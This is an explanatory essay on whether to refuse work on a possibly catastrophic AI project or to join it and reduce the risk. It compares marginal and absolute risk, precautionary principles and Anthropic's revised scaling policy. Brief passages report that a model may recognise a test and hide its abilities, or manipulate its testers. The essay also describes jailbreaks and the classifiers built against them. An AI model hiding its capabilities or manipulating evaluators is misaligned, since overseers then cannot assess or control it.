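# Refusing to Contribute or Reducing Harm from Within: What to Do When a Catastrophic Risk Seems Unavoidable

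## The choice and the terms needed to discuss it

Some people believe that a technology or project could cause a catastrophe and will go ahead whatever they do. They can refuse to contribute, or they can take part and try to make it somewhat safer. Nuclear physicists have faced this choice, as have aid workers in camps controlled by armed groups. Most recent writing on the choice concerns advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because several heads of leading AI companies have said publicly that their technology might cause civilization-scale harm. Some writers defend refusal and others defend participation. A few hold a third view, that partial protection can make the eventual failure worse.

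### An engineer's decision

Suppose a company building an AI system offers an engineer a job making it safer. She thinks there is roughly a 10% chance that the system will cause a catastrophe, meaning the deaths of many millions of people. She is good at this kind of work and expects to make the system somewhat safer, but not to remove the danger. She also expects the company to finish the system with or without her, since it has plenty of money and other applicants.

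Her 10% is within the range of estimates that others in this field have given. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects several. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization at between 10 and 25 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" when an interviewer asked about the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI. These are guesses, as the essay acknowledges. For comparison, it cites bridge engineers, who generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Her estimate is at least ten thousand times as high.

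People in her position ask themselves whether they should be there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he was working on AI risks by 2016, found no easy answers, and was haunted by doubt about whether he belonged in the field.

The engineer has four options:

- She can refuse, and use her skills on something else. The company then hires another applicant or leaves the post empty, and she has no say in which.
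- She can join to reduce the risk, and accept that part of what she does may also help the company to finish the system.
- She can join on conditions. She might insist on the freedom to speak publicly about dangers she finds, or agree with the company on a limit beyond which she will resign.
- She can work to stop the project, for instance by campaigning for a law against it.

Some of these options can be combined. A person who refuses the job may also campaign against the project, and a person who takes it may press for regulation from inside the company. A person who joins on certain conditions needs someone who can enforce them, because if the company can break its promise without consequences, she is in roughly the same position as if she had joined without one.

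*Making Sense of the Death Race* describes a researcher who, like the engineer, reasons that the company will probably destroy the world even if he stays away, but who takes the job for the salary and the status. In this report, the engineer has no such motive and would earn the same wherever she worked, which leaves the question of what a conscientious person should do.

### Five basic terms

A village bonfire can illustrate the terms. It is August, the grass is dry, and some villagers plan to light a large fire in a field beside the houses.

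A **hazard** is the technology, project or practice that could cause the catastrophe. In the village, it is the bonfire. In the engineer's case, it could be either the system her company is building or all systems of that kind, whoever builds them. The distinction matters because a person can be quite sure that somebody will build such a system but much less sure that this company will.

**Withholding** means declining to contribute to a hazard, as a villager does when he keeps his firewood at home. People in a technical field can withhold labour, money, parts or equipment, and they can withhold knowledge by not publishing a result that would advance the work. Withholding differs from prevention. Keeping his wood at home does not put out anyone's fire, and if the villager also calls the fire service, that is a separate act that needs its own justification.

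An **incremental mitigation** is a measure that lowers the probability or severity of a catastrophe without making the hazard safe. A villager who stands by with buckets of water provides one. Waiting for a week of rain would not count, because the danger would then be nearly gone. The filters that AI companies use to block requests for help with biological weapons are incremental mitigations. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic commits to maintaining such filters and other protections, but adds that it cannot guarantee that these will work against attackers who keep adapting.

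The **precautionary norm** is the rule that one should not contribute to a possible catastrophe without strong evidence that contributing is safe or necessary. Villagers who follow it bring no wood until somebody has shown that the fire cannot reach the houses, or that the village needs the fire badly enough to justify the risk. The norm puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to contribute, but it does not forbid contributing outright. It differs from the precautionary principle of environmental law, which mainly guides governments, in that it applies to anyone about to contribute.

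The **unavoidability claim** is the claim that the hazard will arise at about the same time and in about the same form whether or not a given party contributes. One example is "They will light it on Saturday whether or not I bring wood". Elon Musk gave a well-known example in June 2025 when he explained why he had stopped holding back on AI and humanoid robots, saying "it's happening whether I do it or not".

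Each part of that definition can fail separately. Without one villager's wood, the others may light a smaller fire, or light it two weeks later, after rain. A claim of unavoidability is also always about a particular person or organization. It may be true for a villager with one armful of branches but false for the farmer who owns the field. The researcher in *Making Sense of the Death Race* relies on two such claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that his employer, OpenAI, would go on without him, and the second is that Google would go on if OpenAI closed.

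### Absolute and marginal risk

The 10% risk that the engineer assigns to the project does not measure the difference she would make. Other companies are building similar systems, and any of them might cause the catastrophe. Suppose she therefore estimates the total risk from all of these companies over the next twenty years, and arrives at 30% if she refuses the job and 29% if she takes it.

**Absolute risk** is the probability that a party's own activity causes the catastrophe. For the project that she would be joining, this is 10%. **Marginal risk** is the change in total risk that a party's activity makes, given what others are doing. It is a subtraction:

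marginal risk = (total risk with the activity) − (total risk without it) = 29% − 30% = −1 percentage point

The minus sign means that the world is slightly safer with her in the job. She would nevertheless be helping to run a project with one chance in ten of causing a catastrophe. There is no contradiction here, as one can see by working out where the percentages come from. Assume, to keep the sum simple, that the project and its rivals succeed or fail independently. The world escapes only if the project causes no catastrophe and the rivals cause none either, so that

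total risk = 1 − (1 − project's risk) × (1 − rivals' risk)

If the engineer takes the job, the project's risk is 10% and the total risk is 29%, which implies that the rivals' risk is about 21.1%. If she refuses, the rivals' risk stays the same and the total is 30%, which implies that the project's risk is about 11.3%. Her work therefore lowers the project's risk from about 11.3% to 10%, a difference too small for her rough first estimate to show. She cannot reduce the remaining risk, which is most of the total.

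Marginal risk also depends on whose activity is in question. The company could do the same subtraction for the whole project, and the result would depend on what the rivals would do if the project did not exist.

| Activity | Total risk with it | Total risk without it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer takes the job | 29% | 30% | −1 point |
| The company runs the project, and rivals would be no more dangerous without it | 29% | 21.1% | +7.9 points |
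| The company runs the project, and without it rivals would absorb its staff and customers and reach a risk of 32% | 29% | 32% | −3 points |

The engineer can therefore be right that she reduces the risk while the company that employs her increases it. The company's project lowers the total risk if the rivals' risk without it would be above 29%, and raises the total if that risk would be lower. Nobody can observe the world without the project, so the figure for that world is always an estimate. Amodei writes that Anthropic, if it operated as its founders intended, could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist, which is the kind of claim shown in the last row.

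Anthropic's policy uses both ideas. It describes a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that the risks from the company's own systems are relatively lower in light of the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. This is looser than the subtraction above, since a risk can be relatively low and still add to the total, and it assumes that the risks from other systems are unavoidable. The company also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if their marginal contribution is limited.

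It helps to know both the marginal change in risk and the absolute risk. A fall in total risk from 30% to 29% is the same marginal change as a fall from 3% to 2%, though most people would think very differently about working in those two worlds. Similarly, an absolute risk of 10% could describe a project whose alternative is a safe world or one whose alternative is a more dangerous project. Someone who applies the bridge engineers' standard to the project will turn the job down, while someone who looks only at the change in total risk will accept it.

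### The dispute and the questions that divide it

The recent dispute took shape in early 2023 in two posts on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI-safety researchers write. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) applied something close to the precautionary norm to anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. A reply, *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, denied that holding back is automatically the safe option. The disagreement matters more now that AI companies cite their competitors when they set their safety rules. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause in February 2026, partly because it might fall behind less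 careful rivals. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

People who agree on the size of the danger can still give the engineer opposite advice because they answer some of the following questions differently.

1. Is the hazard really unavoidable, or could people still prevent it, delay it or change the form it takes?
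2. How much does one participant change, for better or worse, once one allows for what others would have done in her place?
3. Does the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail and of distrusting a design until there is a sound reason to think it cannot, support doing nothing, doing a little, or neither?
4. When one party holds back, do others follow its example or take its place?
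5. Does a person bear responsibility for a catastrophe to which she contributed if it would have happened without her?

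## The case for refusing to contribute

Conjecture, an AI safety company, argues that the precautionary norm should place a heavy burden of proof even on someone who thinks the hazard will arrive anyway. It calls speeding up public progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, "obviously bad" if one puts the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Conjecture accepts that circumstances may sometimes require this, but compares it to theft, which most people agree is occasionally necessary, though they want much better evidence than usual before accepting an argument for a particular theft. It wants contributions to AGI held to the same standard, so the case for one "should be overwhelming" and not just convincing.

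### Why a plausible argument is too little

Part of the reason is that people who make AI more capable can win venture capital, publications and prestige, and Conjecture thinks the rewards for making it safe are much smaller. People therefore look harder for reasons to advance the technology and find them sooner, whether or not the reasons are good.

Suppose, for illustration, that contributing helps in only one case out of ten, and that so many people are looking for arguments in favor of it that somebody produces a plausible one in 95% of the cases where it helps and 80% of the cases where it does harm. An engineer who hears a plausible argument should raise her estimate that contributing helps from 10% to only about 12%. If somebody produces an overwhelming argument in 30% of the helpful cases and only 1% of the harmful ones, hearing one should raise her estimate from 10% to about 77%.

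Conjecture also points out that a group can advance AI for the sake of safety without anyone else's agreement, so groups will do this more often than they should. Suppose ten groups are each considering whether to publish the same harmful result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that publication would help. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The other groups cannot undo the mistake, because nobody can withdraw knowledge once it is public.

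The history of the leading AI companies fits this pattern. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each group had a reason to think its participation would help, and there are now four competitors.

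A safety researcher may reason that her work speeds up AI only slightly, but if every safety researcher reasons this way, their combined effect may be large. There is also no theory that predicts which abilities are safe in which model, so Conjecture compares each advance to rolling a die that becomes more heavily weighted towards catastrophe as models improve.

These are good reasons to distrust arguments for contributing, but they do not establish that refusal is the right default. The comparison with theft assumes that contributing does harm unless somebody proves otherwise, which a defender of participation denies. The engineer thinks her work would lower the risk. Incentives also vary between workplaces. If her friends admire caution and disapprove of anyone who joins a leading AI company, she has reason to distrust her arguments for refusing too.

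The norm also needs a boundary, because some safety research makes AI more capable. In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, Soares (2023) based the boundary on purpose. He asked people who advance the frontier directly and for its own sake to stop, but exempted those who do so as a regretted by-product of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The engineer would probably fall under his exemption, whereas Conjecture would still want overwhelming evidence from her. One commenter objected that nobody would think the request applied to them, since everyone involved could claim the exemption. Soares conceded that some people would rationalize like this, but thought that plenty of others were openly advancing AI and were worth asking. The commenter's point favours Conjecture's stricter version, because people can easily claim an exemption that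 depends on motive, and others would struggle to check whether they qualify.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

The norm is closely related to the precautionary principle, whose basic idea the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives as "better safe than sorry". Asbestos is a standard example of what the principle is meant to prevent. Regulators often disregarded possible harms for lack of scientific proof, and by the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies the principle to AI and concludes that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is.

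In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrow version that he called the core precautionary principle. It uses the maximin rule, which tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who always followed this rule would never cross a road. Gardiner, who drew on John Rawls, therefore restricted it to decisions that meet certain conditions:

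- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
- They care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
- The threats are realistic, so that far-fetched possibilities do not count.

Governments that could jointly halt the building of dangerous AI might meet these conditions, but only if they cared little about the cures for disease that AI might bring. The engineer lacks reliable probabilities and faces a realistic threat, but none of her options has a guaranteed minimum. If she refuses, other people may still build a system that kills many millions. The worst outcome is the same whether she joins or not, so maximin gives her no reason to prefer either option.

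Philosophers also disagree about whether Gardiner found the right principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that his version doesn't match people's intuitions. It argues that several precautionary practices from navigation match them better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk supports the principle better than aversion to unknown probabilities does. If so, an engineer who fully trusted her 10% estimate might still appeal to precaution.

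The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general objection to the strong version of the principle. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, an article for the Cato Institute, he explains that this version reverses the burden of proof and applies even to threats that are neither serious nor irreversible. But every course of action creates some risk, including inaction. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. A principle that forbids creating risks therefore forbids everything and, as Sunstein (2003) writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, "leads in no direction at all". The engineer's norm applies only to catastrophes, but the objection still applies to it, because she expects a 30% chance of catastrophe if she refuses and 29% if she joins.

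The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that anyone who applies the principle must first choose a version of it that specifies how much harm, and how much evidence of harm, calls for a precaution. That version must not also rule out the precaution it recommends. For example, a version that requires governments to avoid any activity that could plausibly lead to catastrophe rules out burning coal and oil without limit, but it permits a moderate carbon tax, which may be expensive but could not plausibly lead to catastrophe.

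The reply works in that case because only one of the two policies could be catastrophic. But both of the engineer's options could be catastrophic, and the result of the test depends on how she words the standard.

| Standard | Joining (total risk 29%) | Refusing (total risk 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid any choice that leaves a plausible route to catastrophe | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Avoid taking part in anything that could plausibly cause a catastrophe | Ruled out | Allowed |
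| Avoid any choice that raises the total risk | Allowed | Ruled out |

With the wording in the top row, Sunstein is right and the principle gives her no guidance. The other two wordings both pass Steel's test, but they support opposite choices. To choose between them, she has to decide whether precaution concerns what she takes part in or what happens in the world, and she can't settle that by testing for consistency.

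The quality of her evidence may do more to support refusing. Several heads of AI companies have publicly given estimates of the danger of AI that are close to her 10%. The 1 percentage point of harm from refusing, by contrast, rests on her own guess about how well an unknown replacement would do the job. If her standard requires more evidence than one person's guess, it may rule out joining but not refusing. A critic can answer that the 10% is also a guess, though more people share it.

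Steel's reply also works better for a group than for one person. If everyone able to build the system refused, nobody would build it, and their joint refusal would not lead to catastrophe in any comparable way. A treaty could therefore satisfy even the wording in the top row, which a lone refusal does not. This suits the argument of Druzin and colleagues, who address states.

### Marginal risk as a standard

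The standard in the bottom row of the table is a choice's marginal risk. *marginal risk is bs*, a post in David Krueger's newsletter The Real AI, argues against using this standard in AI policy. Krueger imagines a laboratory that does gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. The staff then learn that another laboratory is just as careless, which doesn't make their own carelessness any more acceptable.

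Krueger adds that a company can satisfy a limit on marginal risk without slowing down. Suppose the rules allow a release only if it adds no more than 1 percentage point to the total risk, and a company wants to release a model that would add 5 points. It can instead release five models in succession, each adding 1 point, and add the same amount of risk by the same date. A limit on how much risk a company may add per year would prevent this, but he had not seen anyone propose one.

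The total risk also depends on the number of companies. Krueger writes that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. If the risks are independent, the exact figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. After six months at this rate, the total would reach about 45%, even though no company had added more than 1% in any month.

Krueger concedes in a footnote that simple multiplication overstates the danger. If two AI systems would each have killed everyone, the second adds nothing to the harm. The companies also use similar technology, so their systems may all turn out safe or all turn out dangerous. If the risks were perfectly correlated, ten companies that each posed a 1% risk would together pose a 1% risk. But when there are more developers, they may compete harder and take more chances.

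In the comments, a reader worked through an example with three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The fate of the world depends on the first developer to succeed, and that developer has a 10% chance of having made its system safe enough. The reader compared three developers with two, and the same method gives the figures for one.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
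|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The reader meant the example to correct Krueger's assumption that each of three developers would account for about a third of the total risk, but it also strengthens his case. Each developer can truthfully claim that it adds only 2.9 percentage points to the risk the other two already create. Those additions sum to less than 9 points, while the total risk is 89%. A regulator who judged each company by its marginal risk might approve all three, and would find it easier to approve them the more dangerous the situation already was.

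Companies seem to adjust their standards to their rivals. According to *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article in The Business Times, nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds at which their models would warrant caution, then moved them as competition increased.

A commenter on Krueger's post replied that he had misunderstood why people join. According to the commenter, nobody defends work on AGI by saying it adds little risk; people do the work because they think they are improving the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that he was criticizing marginal risk as an institutional standard, not any particular person's reasons. His arithmetic counts against a company that admits to adding risk and calls the amount small. The engineer, however, expects to lower the total risk by 1 point, and if ten people each did that, the combined effect would be good.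 The arithmetic counts against her only if she is wrong about the direction of her effect, and Conjecture's warning about well-rewarded arguments applies to that judgment.

### Accumulating risk and missing consent

Häggström objects to what the AI companies are doing regardless of how they compare with one another. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's decision about whether to release GPT-5, which was still pending when he wrote in August 2025. Both the potential benefit and the potential loss were far greater than in the taxi, and he put the loss at eight billion lives. Nobody had a reliable estimate of its probability, and OpenAI, unlike the taxi driver, had not asked the people it would put at risk.

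He then considers what level of risk people might accept. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes this figure seriously but does not rest his case on it, because philosophers still dispute how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous harm. He turns instead to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers.

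Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If 2% is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one, and for every model from every rival company, so that extinction becomes more likely than survival after a few dozen releases. The arithmetic supports him:

chance of survival after 34 releases = 0.98³⁴ ≈ 50.3%

chance of survival after 35 releases = 0.98³⁵ ≈ 49.3%

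To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of at most about 0.058%, or roughly 1 in 1,700. If each project instead carried the 10% risk that the engineer assigns to her company's, the chance of survival would fall below half after seven projects.

The calculation assumes that each release carries an independent 2% risk. Krueger's footnote gives a reason to doubt this. If the 2% mostly reflects uncertainty about whether this kind of AI is dangerous at all, then each harmless release is evidence that the next will be harmless, and the total risk rises more slowly. However, this evidence is weak when the next model is much more capable. A company relying on it would have to explain why the new abilities do not matter.

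Häggström judges the current risk to be above 10%, and thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that their tests can show this, because no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet in public use. A model may also recognize a test and hide what it can do. And running a model to test it is itself unsafe if the model is good at manipulating people.

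He sees a precedent in the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945. Physicists on the project had considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and thought this very unlikely, but their report, dated 1946, still called further work on the question "highly desirable". OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 similarly concluded that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources, and called for further research. The physicists and OpenAI turned out to be right about the danger, but they went ahead before they had settled the question.

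Häggström also objects that the public has not consented to the risks of AI. Informed consent in medicine lets each patient refuse treatment, but if everyone on Earth could refuse large engineering projects, a single objector could stop any of them. He therefore asks for democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he observes that no such elections have taken place. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, similarly want governments, academics and civil society to help set the risk thresholds above which a company may not release a model, because the risks fall on everyone.

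The demand for consent applies more strongly to the company than to the engineer. Suppose that the taxi driver has already decided to jump the bridge, and one passenger knows how to improve his chances of landing safely. The other passengers would presumably want her to help. Similarly, the public might object to the project but still prefer that the engineer work on it if it is going ahead regardless.

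### Leaving the work to the least careful

If only conscientious people follow a rule of refusal, they leave the project and everyone else stays. The engineer's absence alone would raise the project's risk from 10% to about 11.3%. If many people like her refuse, the company may lose most of the staff who would have noticed a fault or objected to a release. The same can happen between countries. One commenter asked Soares why his request would have any effect "given that China exists". A very high standard of evidence makes this problem worse, since the people most likely to follow it are those who take the danger most seriously.

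Defenders of refusal can answer that a person who refuses can still speak out, giving up some influence over one project in order to oppose all of them. Krueger founded Evitable, which aims to inform and organize the public and to end the race to superintelligence. Häggström wants strict regulation, first in the United States and then by international agreement, and thinks that polls in Western countries show a silent majority in favour of slowing down.

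Jacob Coxon did something like this in September 2026. He had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and when he resigned he publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026) reports that his statement went viral and attracted some legislators' attention, although policy experts had told the magazine's reporter in August that Congress was unlikely to legislate in its current session. Within days Amodei published an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies and a controlled pace of development. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported the proposal, and that President Trump rejected it.

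The order of events does not prove that Coxon's resignation caused any of this. Resigning was also not the only way to speak out. Evan Hubinger, a current Anthropic employee who leads a safety team there, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at around 10%. Still, leaving may make a warning more credible. GZERO Media suspects AI companies of exaggerating the power of their models to attract investors, and someone who has resigned is less open to that suspicion.

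By the engineer's figures, her refusal raises total risk by 1 percentage point. If a strict law would reduce the total from 30% to 10%, her refusal would have to raise the chance of such a law by 5 percentage points to offset that increase, since 5% of 20 points is 1 point. Few individuals have that much influence. A hundred people who resigned together might, but their departure would also do more damage to safety inside the company. And only the influence she gains by refusing counts, because she could campaign for the same law as an employee. Public refusal therefore makes most sense for someone whose departure would attract wide attention, who could not speak freely if she stayed, or whose work inside would have reduced the risk very little.

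## The case for taking part in order to reduce the risk

Someone whose work inside a project would make it much safer has a reason to set the precautionary norm aside. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. The hazard will arise anyway.
2. The participant is more careful than whoever would take its place.
3. Taking part gives the participant access, influence or knowledge that outsiders lack.
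4. The speed that the participant adds costs less safety than its other effects gain.

The argument can hold even if the project is unsafe, as long as the danger would be greater without the participant. On this view, people should set aside the norm against contributing once there is good reason to think that refusing does more harm.

### What follows if a premise fails

The argument can be written as a sum:

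reduction in total risk = gain from greater care + gain from access − cost of added speed − cost of supporting a project that might otherwise have stopped

If the first premise is false, the participant has to count the reduction in risk that she might have achieved by refusing. By the engineer's figures, if her refusal ended her company's project and its rivals carried on as before, the total risk would fall from 30% to about 21.1%, or by 8.9 percentage points. About an 11% chance of this would be enough to cancel the 1-point reduction she would achieve by joining. One engineer seldom has that much power over a company, though a founder or a large investor might.

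Her 1 point depends entirely on the second premise, since she calculated it by comparing herself with a replacement. If the next applicant would be just as careful, her care doesn't make the project any safer, and if the next applicant would be better at the job, she makes the project more dangerous by taking it.

If the third premise is false, she could do as much good from outside, for instance by publishing safety research or helping to draft a law, without speeding up the project. How far the premise holds depends on the work. A researcher needs inside access to study how a company trains its newest model, but not to study older or openly available models.

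The fourth premise concerns acceleration. If each extra month of preparation would lower the total risk by 0.2 points, the engineer would cancel her 1-point reduction by bringing the hazard forward five months. She is unlikely to do that alone, but a leading company might, because its rivals try to keep up. Amodei says that a company at the front can pull others towards better practices more strongly, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the first does not justify the second, because even the best practices on offer are still far from adequate.

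The size of the participant matters throughout. The engineer is a small part of a large project, so she can be fairly sure of the first and fourth premises but can't gain much. A leading company may have a great deal of influence, which makes it harder to claim that the hazard would arrive at the same time without the company.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic has published both a promise to limit its AI development and its reasons for withdrawing that promise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model able to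 cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's promise to pause had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, trace how it grew. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy onwards, it could do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

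Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced most of this.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead without adequate safeguards | Forbidden, except under the escape clause | Usually allowed, but Anthropic must publish its assessment of the risks and explain why the benefits justify them |
| Stronger safeguards in future | Anthropic promised a high standard and could lower it if rivals did less | Anthropic promises a lower standard and will raise it if rivals do as much or if it has a clear lead |
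| Security against theft by states | A requirement for Anthropic at a later level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safety goals | Whatever would make the risk acceptably low | Public goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable, with no duty to stop if it misses them |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. Its main reason for the change was that the total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

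This is the second premise applied to companies. It holds if Anthropic's rivals are less careful and would not slow down even if Anthropic did. It also assumes that a company that paused would soon lose its influence, which is more plausible for a two-year pause than for a two-month one.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly, and the American political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to introduce the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that security capable of stopping the most skilled state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

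Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation has arisen.

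It has revised the policy four times since February. In April it made explicit that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it to. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, the power to demand an outside review of its risk assessments. Version 3.4, from July, limited access to the complete assessments to a group of at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with ordinary clearance had access.

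On 30 November 2026, Anthropic slowed down on its own, postponing the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained AI to research future ones. Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

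### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives the fullest defence of the change. Karnofsky led Anthropic's work on the new version, though he writes in his own name. In 2023 he had helped METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea behind such policies. He says he wanted companies to work harder on safeguards and to try out practices that governments could later require, and that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals.

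Karnofsky wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", though he does not value profits for their own sake. He thinks burdensome measures with modest benefits take safety staff away from more useful work, tempt their colleagues to satisfy the wording of a rule and ignore its purpose, and eventually turn people against safety measures in general. He also thinks improvements in safety can matter without being dramatic.

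Karnofsky's standard is a good way to decide which measures to take first, but it is less useful for deciding whether to go ahead. Suppose a company has adopted every measure that adds a lot of safety for the effort involved, and the remaining risk is still 10%. The standard does not require the company to stop, although the old policy did, at least on paper.

He answers that stopping alone would achieve little, because for a long time nobody will be able to show whether the risk is low or high. He gives the example of biological weapons. Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards (ASL-3) in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people build such weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such trials take so long that more powerful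 models are available by the time they finish. The same difficulty arose with AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but it found such automation increasingly hard to rule out and its assessments more subjective than it would like.

Karnofsky expects that a company pausing alone in such conditions would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also argues that the leading company is the most credible one to propose that everyone slow down, so a company that drops back may lose influence over any such agreement.

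Whether a lone pause is worthwhile depends heavily on how others react to it. Suppose the total risk is 29% if the engineer's company takes part and 32% if it leaves the field to its rivals. By itself, a pause then adds 3 points of risk. But suppose it might also persuade governments to pass a law that would cut the total to 10%, and that they would not pass one otherwise. The pause would then need about a 14% chance of persuading them to be worthwhile, because 14% of the 22-point drop from 32% to 10% is about 3 points. In early 2026, Karnofsky evidently thought the chance was much lower. He accepts that it could rise, and that pausing alone might one day be the best option, but he does not trust anyone to write down the right conditions in advance.

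A supporter of the precautionary norm would conclude from the same uncertainty that a company must stop if it can't show that the risk is low, whether or not the public would be impressed. Karnofsky's argument is about what a company can persuade others of, but the risk may be high before anyone can prove it. Anthropic might then spend the most dangerous years waiting for evidence that would justify an alarm.

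The November delay partly tests his prediction. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. The rise suggests that investors did not think the decision was irrational, but a share price can move for many reasons in one day, and the delay followed months of public alarm about AI systems that had broken into other organizations' computers. The delay was also six weeks, far shorter than the pause, possibly lasting years, that Karnofsky feared the old policy would require. Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

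### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky's best evidence that taking part can reduce risk comes from work on jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without the policy. Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, largely because the policy pressured them to.

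Once the filters had been invented, engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure companies offering Anthropic's models elsewhere used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous, but a public goal with a senior employee responsible for it gave them a reason to cooperate. When someone proposed weakening a protection, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next published report.

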